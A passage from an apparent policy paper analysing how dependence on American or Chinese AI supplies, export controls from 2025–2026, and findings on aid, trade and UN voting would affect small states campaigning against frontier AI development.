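However, the 3.2% figure is a forecast for 2035. A cut-off in 2026 would take away tools that many firms in Singapore have only begun to use, and it would cost the full 3.2% only if it lasted into the 2030s. If AI delivers anything like the growth that governments hope for, D will rise every year. A small state would then risk less by campaigning now than by waiting, provided the supplier would not still be retaliating a decade later. This matters most for countries like Kenya and Ghana, since nearly all of their D lies in the future.

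### What a cut-off would take away

A provider state could stop several different things, with very different effects.

| What the provider state stops | What the small state loses | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model | Every service built on that model, at once | Services that can switch to another model |
| Cloud access | AI services, and also the databases and websites on the same servers | Anything on the state's own machines |
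| Sales of new chips | Room to expand, and later replacements for worn-out chips | Chips already installed |
| Access to the next frontier model | Improvements it does not yet have | Everything it uses today |

Customers can lose access to a closed model suddenly. When an American order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide in June 2026, businesses that relied on them had to stop mid-task. But a business can often switch to a competing model, so the damage may fade within weeks. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the customers were sensitive to the loss but not very vulnerable to it.

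Losing access to cloud computing would be far worse. In December 2021 an accidental fault at one Amazon site in Virginia froze banking apps, warehouses and security cameras across the eastern United States. Lehdonvirta and colleagues use the episode to suggest what deliberately cutting off service could do to a country that relies on the cloud, though they consider a complete and lasting loss of access very unlikely.

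Open-weight models keep working after a cut-off only if the state has somewhere to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, so a government would need at least two servers to run one copy, and more to serve many users at once. Most governments can afford that, but they have to buy the chips before a dispute begins. Smaller open-weight models need much less memory and are enough for many routine tasks. If a government runs its model on an American company's cloud, Washington can still have it switched off.

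A downloaded model also falls behind as others improve. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could restrict its companies' future releases, which would expose the states that treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American pressure. Moonshot describes K3 as "open frontier intelligence", so a campaign against all frontier projects would target the developers of the models that campaigning states would fall back on. If the campaign succeeded, the supply of better open-weight models would probably slow, though states would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

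Access to the next frontier model is the hardest thing to value. A state that was a year behind might barely notice in its office work, but the delay could matter for defence against hackers, who may have the newest models when the defenders do not. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after a ransomware attack on its government, before AI was a plausible cause. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, but that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. A small state with a limited budget would probably gain more from fixing those than from subscribing to the best model.

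A state that campaigns to stop frontier development stands to lose today's AI services and any improvements that would continue under a ban. Missing the next frontier model is only partly a loss, since the state wants to prevent that model. But if its campaign fails, the model will be built anyway and other countries will have it first.

### What the provider states need from others

Neither the United States nor China makes everything it needs for AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make the chips it designs. If the Netherlands refused to export the machines, chip factories would be unable to expand, which would hamper frontier AI within a few years.

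The Netherlands has the strongest foreign leverage over frontier AI because ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. It is unlikely to use that leverage against frontier projects, because it isn't entirely free to do so. ASML depends on core American technology, and under American pressure the Dutch government doesn't allow it to sell these machines to China, so the United States already partly controls how the leverage is used. The Netherlands also cast the only vote against the nuclear ban treaty, which the United States opposed.

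Minerals are more widely spread. Tanner and colleagues list minerals and energy among AI's choke points, and name South Africa and Indonesia as leaders in AI's physical inputs. Neither country could build frontier AI soon, and both argued for a nuclear ban in 2016. But a mineral exporter that stopped selling would lose income from all its buyers, most of whom have nothing to do with frontier AI, and other exporters could fill part of the gap. An export ban would make sense only if several producers joined it.

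Some small states have sites that American and Chinese companies want. Chinese firms cannot freely import Nvidia's best chips, so they rent them through clouds in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment finds solid evidence of this practice, and data-centre experts told Asia Times that Chinese firms can easily get access to high-end Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. American companies may need more foreign sites too, because opposition to new data centres is growing at home. In one survey that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the share of Americans opposed to a local data centre rose by 12 percentage points in four months.

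A host government could use this demand as leverage, but it would risk its own investment, and a company could build in another country instead. Its leverage over Chinese firms also lasts only as long as Washington lets them rent the chips. Most small states have no such site, so they lack this leverage.

### Whether a state could do without them

Tanner and colleagues conclude that complete self-reliance in AI is "structurally infeasible for almost any country". AI needs minerals, energy, chips, networks, data, models and skilled people, and a few countries dominate the supply of several of these. Their institutes, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, take donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would lose business if countries became self-reliant. They disclose the donations and deny that the money influenced the findings. Dale reaches a similar conclusion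 from his own survey. He thinks only China is arguably self-sufficient on a strict definition, and that the United States comes close only because it can influence its foreign suppliers.

The cost of training makes the case even stronger for small states. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of frontier training grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. No small state could match the leaders' spending today. Even if one did and then kept its budget constant, three years later that budget would cover an eighth of the cost at the slower rate and about a fortieth at the faster one.

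Attempts at partial independence have a mixed record. France launched a "sovereign cloud" project in 2009 and shut it down in 2020, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues think such national clouds lack the scale to compete. Governments are trying again, though. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, lists more infrastructure projects announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80% of the investment, so most small states are hardly involved.

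Many of the products sold as sovereign AI come from the same American companies. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* reviews such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It finds that they give countries more domestic control over computing and data, but often rearrange dependence. According to CIO Dive's summary of the study, a country that builds on Nvidia's package would find it costly to switch to another chipmaker, and OpenAI's offer gives local access to its models without control of the underlying systems.

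But a campaigning state needs much less than complete self-reliance. Woodward and Rogoyski separate training frontier models, which is out of reach for nearly everyone, from running models, controlling data and governing how people use AI, which are within reach. Under the inequality, a state has to replace only enough of what it buys, about 75% in the starting example. A tax office that uses AI to sort letters could probably replace what it buys with an open-weight model on its own servers. A bank that relies on the newest closed model to spot intruders could not, and a country whose growth plans depend on American cloud investment would have even more trouble replacing what it lost.

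## Chip export rules and model cut-offs, 2025–2026

Whether a campaigning state would need substitutes depends on q, the chance that its campaigning leads the provider state to cut it off. If Washington or Beijing meant to punish critics this way, their rules about who can buy chips and use models might show some sign of it. Since January 2025 the United States has issued, dropped or threatened several such measures, while China has published less. No published rule appears to name criticism as a ground for refusing supplies, but most leave officials enough freedom to refuse for that reason without saying so.

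### The Diffusion Rule

American chip controls began in October 2022 and at first covered China and other countries that Washington distrusted. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended them to the whole world. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the Diffusion Rule, required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted some buyers and capped sales to others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, issued the rule to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and to keep the largest training clusters in places it trusted.

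| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Ireland and Taiwan | Almost free, if the buyer certified that it would not pass the chips on |
| Middle | Every country outside the other two tiers | Licences normally granted up to a national cap, then refused |
| Bottom | China, and more than twenty countries under an American arms embargo | Licences normally refused |

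BIS capped each middle-tier country's chip imports for 2025 to 2027 at 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast a chip calculates. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the cap at roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, or 100,000 if the country's government gave Washington security assurances.

Buyers could also get chips outside the cap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the White House estimated that one customer could import about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. A data-centre operator that passed a security review could install up to 320,000 in a single country by 2027, more than six times the national cap. BIS meant the cap partly to push operators into that review. It set the 320,000 limit about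 a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

These limits were generous for most small states. Fifty thousand chips would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers, enough to run 3,125 copies of Kimi K3 at two servers each. Kenya, where none of the cloud companies in the Oxford census offered AI chips, was far below its cap. The limits mattered more to countries like Malaysia that hoped to host data centres for foreign companies. A top-tier company with BIS's broadest authorization could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside the top tier.

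BIS's Diffusion Rule did not control open-weight models, and it put no new limits on using American models over the internet, even the most advanced ones. A middle-tier government that condemned frontier projects could therefore still have subscribed to their products under the rule.

### The ban treaty's members in the tiers

The tiers BIS assigned to parties to the nuclear ban treaty give a rough check on whether it penalised countries for an earlier campaign. Ireland and New Zealand were in the top tier. At least five parties (Cambodia, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nicaragua and Venezuela) were in the bottom tier because they were already under arms embargoes. Nearly all the others, including Austria, Mexico, Costa Rica and Ghana, were in the middle tier.

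Alliances, rather than a penalty for joining, explain why only two of the 18 top-tier countries belonged to the nuclear ban treaty. Thirteen are under the American nuclear umbrella, Britain and France have their own nuclear weapons, and Taiwan is shut out of UN treaties. The other two, Ireland and New Zealand, had both joined. The middle tier included Austria, which had joined, but also 19 NATO members that had not, among them Poland and Portugal. It also included Singapore, which had abstained on the treaty in 2017.

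This is only weak evidence about AI, because BIS might take a campaign against frontier AI projects more seriously than a speech against nuclear weapons. Such a speech has nothing to do with who should get chips, but the campaign would attack the activity that the rule was meant to keep under American control.

BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. The government had to have measures to prevent diversion of the technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI for the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. Officials can check the first criterion against a country's export laws, but the second is much looser. An official could cite it to demote a country whose government calls American frontier projects illegitimate, since that government is unlikely to be encouraging its companies to use them for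 American foreign policy. When BIS explained the same list of countries for AI models, it described the second criterion in terms of economic benefits and left foreign policy out.

The doubled cap was also open to bargaining, because the State and Commerce Departments would negotiate the assurances with each government. The published text required only a commitment to protect chips in line with American national security interests. If an American diplomat had wanted to link a country's chip quota to its votes at the UN, these talks would have been a natural place to do it, and outsiders would probably not have known.

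The United States can also downgrade a country's export status. In March 2024 it moved Nicaragua into the arms-embargoed group, citing repression at home and military ties with Russia. A country could therefore already lose access to chips over its foreign policy, although Nicaragua's conduct was far more serious than a speech about superintelligence.

### The rules since May 2025

Companies were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would formally rescind it and later replace it. It also warned that day that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law. Middle-tier countries thus escaped the caps, but the main alternative to American chips became riskier to use.

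BIS seems to have withdrawn the Diffusion Rule less completely than its announcement suggested. In January 2026 it published a final rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, that rewrote a paragraph on licence reviews. The paragraph has the number and layout that the Diffusion Rule gave it, so that rule's text had apparently stayed in the code, unenforced, for eight months. If so, a later administration could begin enforcing the tiers without writing a new rule.

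The January 2026 rule loosened controls on China. BIS had refused licences for advanced chips by default, but it now decides case by case on applications to sell chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 to China or Macau. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay supply to American customers, that total sales of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of its sales in the United States, and that the buyer screens its remote users. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment. BIS justified the change as a way to preserve American leadership in AI.

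Countries under arms embargo other than China still face a presumption of refusal, so China has a route to H200-class chips that Cuba and Nicaragua, both parties to the nuclear ban treaty, lack. The United States gave its main AI competitor better terms than two small, hostile countries, which suggests that market size matters a good deal in these decisions. This does little to help small states, because their markets are worth little to Nvidia.

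In March 2026 news organizations reported a draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule that would have sorted buyers by how much computing power they wanted instead of by country. The government withdrew it. The draft rule would probably have been harder to use against a critic that bought few chips, because small orders would attract little scrutiny. But a country planning a large data centre would still have needed approval, and officials could have considered its foreign policy when deciding whether to grant it.

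With the draft gone, the main written limits appear to be the older controls of October 2023 and the January 2026 change for China. The 2023 controls require licences to export advanced chips to several groups of countries that Washington considers risky, including Vietnam and Kazakhstan, and to companies based in arms-embargoed countries, wherever they operate. Ghana and Costa Rica are outside these groups, and their buyers can mostly import advanced chips without asking Washington. They are better off than under the Diffusion Rule, but they have no promised quota to cite if Washington changes its mind.

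### The threat over digital rules

On 25 August 2025 Donald Trump wrote on his platform Truth Social that countries would face extra tariffs and restrictions on American chips unless they removed their digital taxes and regulations. He considered these measures discriminatory against American technology companies.

No chip restriction appears to have followed. Two months earlier, Canada had dropped its digital services tax after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada had more to fear from tariffs than from a chip shortage, and the same is probably true of many small states that export to the United States.

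Trump's threat was about laws and taxes, which cost American companies money. A foreign minister's call at the UN for a ban on superintelligence doesn't immediately cost them anything, but ban campaigns usually lead to laws. Parties to the nuclear ban treaty must prohibit at home what it prohibits, and a similar AI treaty would require its members to pass laws about AI. A law that kept an American company's newest model out of a member state would be the kind of digital regulation Trump had in mind. The risk to a small state may therefore grow as it moves from speeches to ratifying a treaty and passing laws under it.

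### The order of June 2026

In June 2026, the American government showed that it can cut users off from AI models without a system of tiers. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, only days after announcing the two models. The order barred every foreign national from using them, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers, including Americans, but its other models kept working.

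The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the controls on these models the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. By Anthropic's account, officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. The company thought the problem was narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The Commerce Department lifted the controls by about 1 July. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained them. It also notes that they followed a Pentagon decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so a quarrel between the company and its own government may have played some part.

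No foreign government had provoked the order. It applied equally to users in Japan, Ireland and Ghana, and a country that had never criticized American AI was no safer than one that had. This affects the inequality because q includes only the extra risk that comes from campaigning. If a government thinks Washington may cut off foreigners at any time for its own reasons, staying silent protects it less than it seems to. The government also has more reason to keep an open-weight model ready, which would reduce what it stands to lose by campaigning later.

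However, the order showed that Washington could cut off foreign users. When it was preparing the Diffusion Rule, BIS had decided not to restrict access over the internet. Seventeen months later the government closed that access in one evening, without publishing its reasons. Cutting off a single country might be even easier. Anthropic shut out everyone rather than sort its users by nationality, but companies already refuse service to whole countries, and blocking a country for its criticism would not affect customers in the United States.

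The lack of an explanation also makes it harder to find evidence of retaliation. If a government lost access to a model a month after a critical speech, and officials mentioned only national security, outsiders could not show that the speech was the cause, though neighbouring governments might well assume it was.

The suspension lasted about 19 days. If D in the starting example is the value of a year's AI supplies, a cut-off of that length reduces the expected cost of campaigning from 0.2% of GDP to about 0.01%, a tenth of the expected benefit. On these numbers, a brief suspension would not keep a government quiet. But ministers cannot know how long a cut-off will last, and the government imposing it would have a reason to prolong it if it wanted to deter other critics.

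### Pax Silica and the letter to 35 countries

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips, critical minerals and AI models. About two dozen have joined, including Japan, Australia and South Korea. The framework is not binding, but the United States wants members to take part in joint projects and adopt export controls. In June 2026, 35 countries and regions signed a related statement on AI cooperation.

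In July, China started its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* reports that 29 countries signed the agreement creating it. Beijing described the organization's purpose as global governance and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI.

A month later Reuters obtained a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised it as telling them that they could not also join China's framework. The draft does not mention China, but it rules out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", as quoted in the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times (*US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*). Reuters could not establish when the State Department would send the letter,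 or whether it would change the text first. The department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked" documents.

Even if the State Department sent the letter unchanged, the only threat in it would be exclusion from the American group. The quoted passages don't mention refusing chips or models to countries that choose China. But Kazakhstan's government hoped that joining Pax Silica would bring investment, technology transfer and AI infrastructure, so if excluded it would lose some future AI supplies, which are part of D.

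Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both groups, and it is also a party to the nuclear ban treaty. It has critical minerals that the United States wants to keep out of China's hands, which gives it some room to refuse to choose between the two countries. A small state without such minerals would find it harder to belong to both groups.

The phrase about conflicting expectations is broad enough to cover a campaign against frontier AI. If thirty small states founded an organization to prohibit superintelligence, it would hardly duplicate Pax Silica, but its aims would conflict with those of a group that exists to build AI supply chains. The State Department could therefore treat membership as a breach. The quoted parts of the draft give no test for a breach, so American officials would decide.

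The letter, though, responds to countries that side with China, not to countries that criticize the United States. An even-handed campaign would also condemn Chinese projects and would not strengthen Beijing's group. Condemning both countries' projects makes it harder to switch suppliers, but it may also lower q if Washington worries mainly about losing partners to China.

Where a government speaks may therefore matter as much as what it asks for. A small state that joined the Shanghai organization wanting only testing standards would be doing what the draft warns against, while one that demanded a complete ban in the UN General Assembly would not. Most small states have not had to think about the choice yet. The two lists together contain at most 63 different members, which leaves about 130 UN members on neither.

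### China's controls

China has published fewer restrictions on AI exports, but it may be changing its policy on future models. The Straits Times reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, and links this to China's national security agenda.

Beijing can also restrict exports. Its 2020 export control law allows countermeasures against any country that abuses export controls to harm China's security or interests. This provision is aimed at countries that restrict sales to China, and a speech or a UN vote would not trigger it. That year China also began requiring export licences for some AI technologies, including the kind of recommendation software that TikTok uses.

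China has gone furthest in restricting raw materials. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review for uses in the most advanced chips. A month later, after Trump and Xi Jinping met, it suspended the rules for a year. These controls would mostly hurt chipmakers in places like Taiwan and South Korea, and small states would face higher prices or longer waits for chips.

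When China has punished trading partners for political offences, it has usually done so informally, for example through sudden problems at customs, and denied any connection. Its shortage of written rules therefore does not make it a safer country to criticize, and counting its regulations would be the wrong way to estimate q for China.

### Written grounds and official discretion

The measures differ a good deal in how much of the decision appears in a published text.

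| Measure | Ground stated in writing | What officials decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule tiers (2025, not enforced) | Controls on diversion; use of AI in the shared interests of the US and its allies; arms embargoes | Which countries meet the criteria, and whether a government's assurances are good enough |
| Chip sales to China (January 2026) | Chip performance, American supply, sales volume, the buyer's security | Whether to approve each licence |
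| Threat over digital rules (August 2025) | A presidential post about taxes and regulations | Which countries to punish, and how |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | National security, with no published detail | Which models, which users and for how long |
| Pax Silica letter (August 2026 draft) | Membership of initiatives with conflicting expectations | Which initiatives conflict |
| Chinese export controls | National security; countermeasures against other countries' controls | Which licences to approve |

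Criticism does not appear in the middle column, so a government that campaigned against frontier AI projects would break none of the American rules listed, as long as it kept its chips away from embargoed buyers.

A small state that campaigned against frontier AI projects could not rely on American export rules for protection. Those rules exist to serve national security and "foreign policy interests", and a campaign that shamed American companies would plausibly harm those interests. The law exempts export control rules from the usual advance notice and public comment. The January 2026 change took effect the day it was published, and a change that moved a critic to a lower class could too. The Diffusion Rule was in some ways safer for small states than what followed. It treated most of them unfavourably, but it gave them a published quota and a presumption that licences within it would be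 approved. An official who wanted to punish one of them would have had to depart openly from that presumption.

The documents therefore do not show whether q is 2% or 10%. In the starting example the threshold is 5%, so the difference decides whether a state speaks. The documents do suggest which conduct would raise q. The American government has threatened or restricted countries for taxing and regulating its companies, for passing technology to China and for joining China's projects. Neither government has yet published a penalty for a small state that calls for a ban but does none of these things.

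## Statistical studies of dependence and public criticism

Published rules do not show how likely a provider state is to retaliate, but researchers have spent decades measuring how states behave towards countries they depend on for aid, arms or trade. None of these studies covers AI. Most use votes and speeches at the United Nations, where members take public positions every year. According to *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly* (2020), a 1964 study by Alker found that American aid affected some groups of votes, including those on admitting Communist China.

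### Milder criticism in human rights reviews

The Universal Periodic Review provides the closest thing to a measure of public criticism. Each UN member in turn presents its human rights record, and any other member may respond with recommendations. Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first twenty sessions, which began in 2008. They scored the severity of each from 1, for praise or a trivial request such as sharing best practices, to 3, for a demand that the state change its behaviour. States accepted 96% of the recommendations scored 1 and 56% of those scored 3.

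States that speak at a review may differ from those that don't, so Terman and Voeten first estimated whether a state would speak and then how severe its recommendations would be. States that bought arms from the country under review were milder by 0.08 or 0.09 points, depending on the model, which is equivalent to eight or nine recommendations in every hundred dropping one step on the scale. The smaller estimate is only marginally significant.

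The estimate for aid recipients judging their donors changed sign between the two models and was not significant in either. The paper quotes an earlier report in which an African diplomat said he would think twice before criticizing donors such as the United States and Britain. But countries that got a large share of their aid from the state under review were more likely to speak at its review.

Military allies were also milder, but they made 1,454 recommendations at the highest severity level, about 9% of the total at that level.

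Governments expect criticism in these reviews. Every state is reviewed in turn, speakers have about three minutes each, and the country under review has good reason to ask friendly states to use up the speaking time. At Tunisia's review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 speakers congratulated it on its record. A campaign against frontier AI projects would single out two governments and their companies, and it would last for years. States might well be more reluctant to join such a campaign than to criticize each other in these reviews.

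### Votes that move with aid and trade

Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2008), in *Does US aid buy UN general assembly votes?*, studied 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. They measured how often each country matched the United States in the General Assembly, whether by voting yes, voting no, abstaining or being absent. On average, countries matched the United States on 22% of votes, less often than they matched any other G7 country.

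Governments can spend programme aid with few restrictions. In the main estimate, American programme aid worth 1% of the recipient's GDP raised the share of matching votes by about 2 percentage points. Aid for specific projects had no reliable effect.

Aid seems to win Washington more support on the votes it cares about. The State Department has listed important votes since 1983, and the estimate rose to 5.6 points when the three economists counted only those. They found no comparable pattern for the other G7 donors, so aid does not automatically produce compliance, and the donor presumably has to want it and ask for it. A State Department report in 2000 called a country's behaviour at the UN "always relevant" to its relationship with the United States.

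Trade with China appears to affect votes on human rights. The Journalist's Resource's *Foreign policy and trade* summarizes a 2013 study by Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University of trade with China and human rights votes in Africa and Latin America from 1992 to 2006. A 1% increase in trade brought a country's votes 0.02% closer to China's, so doubling trade would bring them at most about 2% closer. The effect was larger when the trade relationship mattered more to the partner's economy, and a typical increase in that importance brought votes 12% closer.

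Flores-Macías and Kreps warn that General Assembly votes are non-binding and so may reveal little about a government's real allegiance. Yet in The Diplomat, Kreps and Flores-Macías (2013) argued that if trade does bring alignment, Washington should put more effort into its trade agenda in both regions.

Other researchers have disagreed about whether trade with China brings alignment with Beijing. Robert Ross (2006) and Scott Kastner (2010) found no link. In *Power Plays and Balancing Acts*, Carmody, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2019) studied annual speeches to the UN General Assembly as well as votes, and found that African states that traded more with China moved closer to the United States, except on human rights votes.

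Flores-Macías and Kreps's results conflict less with those of Carmody's team than they seem to, because Flores-Macías and Kreps looked only at human rights, a subject on which Beijing is sensitive. On other subjects, governments that relied more on China may have wanted to keep some distance from it, as one would expect from Hirschman's 1978 essay. If so, dependence matters most on the issues the stronger state cares about, which would make it harder for dependent states to campaign against frontier AI.

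### The price of meeting the Dalai Lama

Fuchs and Klann (2013), in *Paying a visit*, measured the punishment itself, whereas vote studies measure how states behave when they might face it. China regularly warns governments that their trade will suffer if they receive the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader. Fuchs and Klann analyzed exports to China from 159 countries between 1991 and 2008 using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them.

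A working paper found that countries whose head of state or government had met the Dalai Lama exported less to China than its model predicted. The average fall was 8.1% or 16.9%, depending on the technique, as Mail & Guardian's *China's big economic stick* (2011) reported. Machinery and transport equipment accounted for most of the fall, which disappeared two years after the meeting. *How do firms respond to political tensions*, a follow-up paper, places the effect in 2002 to 2008.

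If a country's exports to China are worth 5% of its GDP, losing 8.1% to 16.9% of those sales would cost it 0.4% to 0.8% of GDP in a year. If it could sell half of the unsold goods elsewhere, the loss would be 0.2% to 0.4%. The percentages of lost sales are averages that include any governments China left alone, so these losses are comparable to the expected cost in the decision rule, which was 0.2% of GDP in the starting example. That cost therefore looks reasonable, at least for a state that offends China on a subject as sensitive as Tibet.

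The main weakness is that leaders chose whether to meet the Dalai Lama. Those who expected to lose most presumably avoided him, and the data don't record their decisions. A typical small state could therefore lose more than the estimated average. To address this, the preprint of *Paying a Visit* used the number of Tibet support groups in a country and the Dalai Lama's travel pattern to predict meetings. This helps, but a public that organizes for Tibet may also harm relations with China in other ways.

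### Refusing the American immunity agreements

The dispute over the International Criminal Court is a closer test of whether dependent states keep their position under pressure. After the court began work in 2002, the United States asked other states, members or not, to promise never to hand Americans over to the court, and threatened to withhold military aid from members that refused.

Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, asked why some states signed agreements with the United States not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, while others refused. Some signed because of American power and the threat of losing military aid. But many of the states that refused emphasized the court's moral value, and those with a strong rule of law at home emphasized their duty to keep a commitment. Kelley concludes that treaties attract states that would have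 complied anyway, but also constrain the states that join them.

Those reasons came from the governments themselves, which have a strong incentive to present a refusal as a matter of principle. Wealth also makes the refusals harder to interpret. Rich countries tend to have a stronger rule of law, and the American law behind the threat exempted NATO members, so many of the states best placed to refuse on principle risked little by refusing.

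Smaller states had more at stake. In July 2003 Costa Rica asked Washington to spare it from a freeze on military aid. Botswana signed an agreement that year and admitted it only after days of denials, according to a press report that Kelley cites. A government can thus comply in private without changing its public position. A member of an AI coalition could likewise stay in it while privately assuring Washington that it would never enforce the ban.

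The timing of a state's commitment may also matter. Terman and Voeten cite Goodliffe and Hawkins's earlier finding that, during the negotiations to create the court, governments' positions followed those of the states they depended on. Kelley studied states that already had a commitment to defend. Together, the two studies suggest that dependence influences a government most while it is still deciding. No treaty against frontier AI exists yet, so small states are still at that stage.

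### Separating dependence from friendship

All of these studies must account for the fact that states tend to depend on their friends. Estonia, for example, is an American ally and shares many of Washington's views on security. It would probably criticize the United States very little even if it bought all its weapons from France. A researcher who compared Estonia with a country hostile to Washington could easily mistake the effect of this agreement for the effect of arms sales.

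Votes can also affect aid. According to work by Lundborg that Dreher and colleagues cite, the United States and the Soviet Union used aid to win support between 1948 and 1979, and recipients offered support to attract aid. The bias does not always exaggerate the effect of dependence. If a donor sends most of its money to wavering governments, its recipients will look disloyal as a group even if the aid is working.

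Terman and Voeten measured friendship between two countries by the similarity of their UN votes. Adding this measure to their model barely changed the estimate for arms buyers, from 0.09 to 0.08. But if aid and trade change UN votes, this adjustment removes part of the effect they were looking for. They also adjusted for each country's general tendency to give or attract harsh criticism. The study's main weakness is that they could not adjust for the particular relationship between two countries, because each pair appears only once or twice in the data.

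Dreher and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of any constant friendship with the United States. To account for friendship that changes, they used an instrument, meaning something that affects aid but has no other connection with votes. Their instrument was aid from the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Donors tend to favour the same countries, so American aid rises along with Swedish aid, but Sweden is very unlikely to be giving aid to win votes for the United States.

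The instrument was weak by the usual statistical test, which makes the result less reliable. The main estimate, 2.1 points for each 1% of GDP, is also more than three times the 0.6 points that the economists got without the instrument.

*International Friends and Enemies* (Kleinman, Liu and Redding, 2021) offers perhaps the best evidence so far on whether dependence changes a country's politics. It studies changes in dependence that had little to do with friendship. China's rapid growth made many countries depend on it more, whatever they thought of its government, and cheaper air travel changed trading patterns elsewhere. Countries that became more dependent on a partner moved closer to it politically, on measures that included UN votes and formal alliances.

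So friendship is probably not the whole explanation. But the result does not show whether these governments feared their partner or had been persuaded to agree with it, perhaps by the kind of lobbies Hirschman described. This matters because a large coalition would help only the governments that were afraid.

### Less criticism or none

The claim that dependence would stop a campaign is much stronger than the claim that it would reduce criticism. A country receiving programme aid worth 10% of GDP, far above the average, would still differ from the United States on more than half of all General Assembly votes if the main estimate holds at that level.

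The estimates for important votes are a better guide to AI, because Washington would surely care about a vote to ban superintelligence. Suppose fifty small states would support a ban if they depended on nobody, but each relies on the United States for AI supplies worth 4% of its GDP, as in the starting example. If those supplies influenced votes as strongly as programme aid did, each state would be about 22 percentage points more likely to vote with the United States, and about eleven of the fifty would change sides. With the estimate without the instrument, 0.7 points for each 1% of GDP, only one or two would change sides.

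That is a large extrapolation from the data. The average country received programme aid worth 0.22% of its GDP, while at least one got budget support worth nearly 47% in a single year, so a few extremely dependent countries could account for the result. AI supplies also differ from aid. But even with the higher figure, 39 states would vote for a ban.

Which states change sides may matter more than how many do. A campaign could survive losing eleven of its least active members, but not the few that would have drafted its resolutions and lobbied other states. An average across countries does not distinguish between these two kinds of loss.

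Dependence may also silence a government on the one subject its supplier considers vital while leaving it free to speak on most others, a pattern that an average would not show. The larger effects on human rights votes and on the State Department's list are consistent with this. Because both the United States and China treat AI as a matter of national security, the effect on a ban campaign could be larger than any that researchers have measured.

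Much of the silence in the human rights reviews had other causes. States spoke in only a quarter of the reviews they could have joined, and buying arms from the country under review made no significant difference to whether they spoke.

Friendly states that do speak up may get a better hearing. Terman and Voeten found that governments were 6 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation from a country one standard deviation closer to them in UN voting, and 8 points more likely for the most severe recommendations. A government can dismiss criticism as hostility more easily when it comes from an enemy, so Ireland would probably embarrass Washington more than Cuba would. However, Terman and Voeten expected dependence itself to give influence only to the supplier, and found that arms buyers did accept more of their suppliers' recommendations. A small state that depends on American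 AI therefore can't count on similar influence in return.

### Withdrawing AI instead of trade or aid

A provider state can withdraw AI much faster than trade or aid. The American order of June 2026 took effect within an evening, whereas a donor often has to wait for its next budget, and trade falls only as contracts end. A government that criticizes its provider could lose access to its model within days, which makes the threat easier to believe. But the provider can also restore access quickly, and a customer that has lost service once has a strong reason to find a substitute. The older studies may therefore understate how much AI dependence would restrain a government at first, and overstate how long the restraint would last.

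Losing access to foreign AI would also hurt different people than losing exports. Fuchs and Klann measured lost exports, which hurt particular firms, such as machinery makers. Foreign AI is an import, and Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, trace leverage to dependence on imports. Losing a cloud service could hurt ministries, banks and hospitals at once, and the lobby for good relations that Hirschman described would then be much broader.

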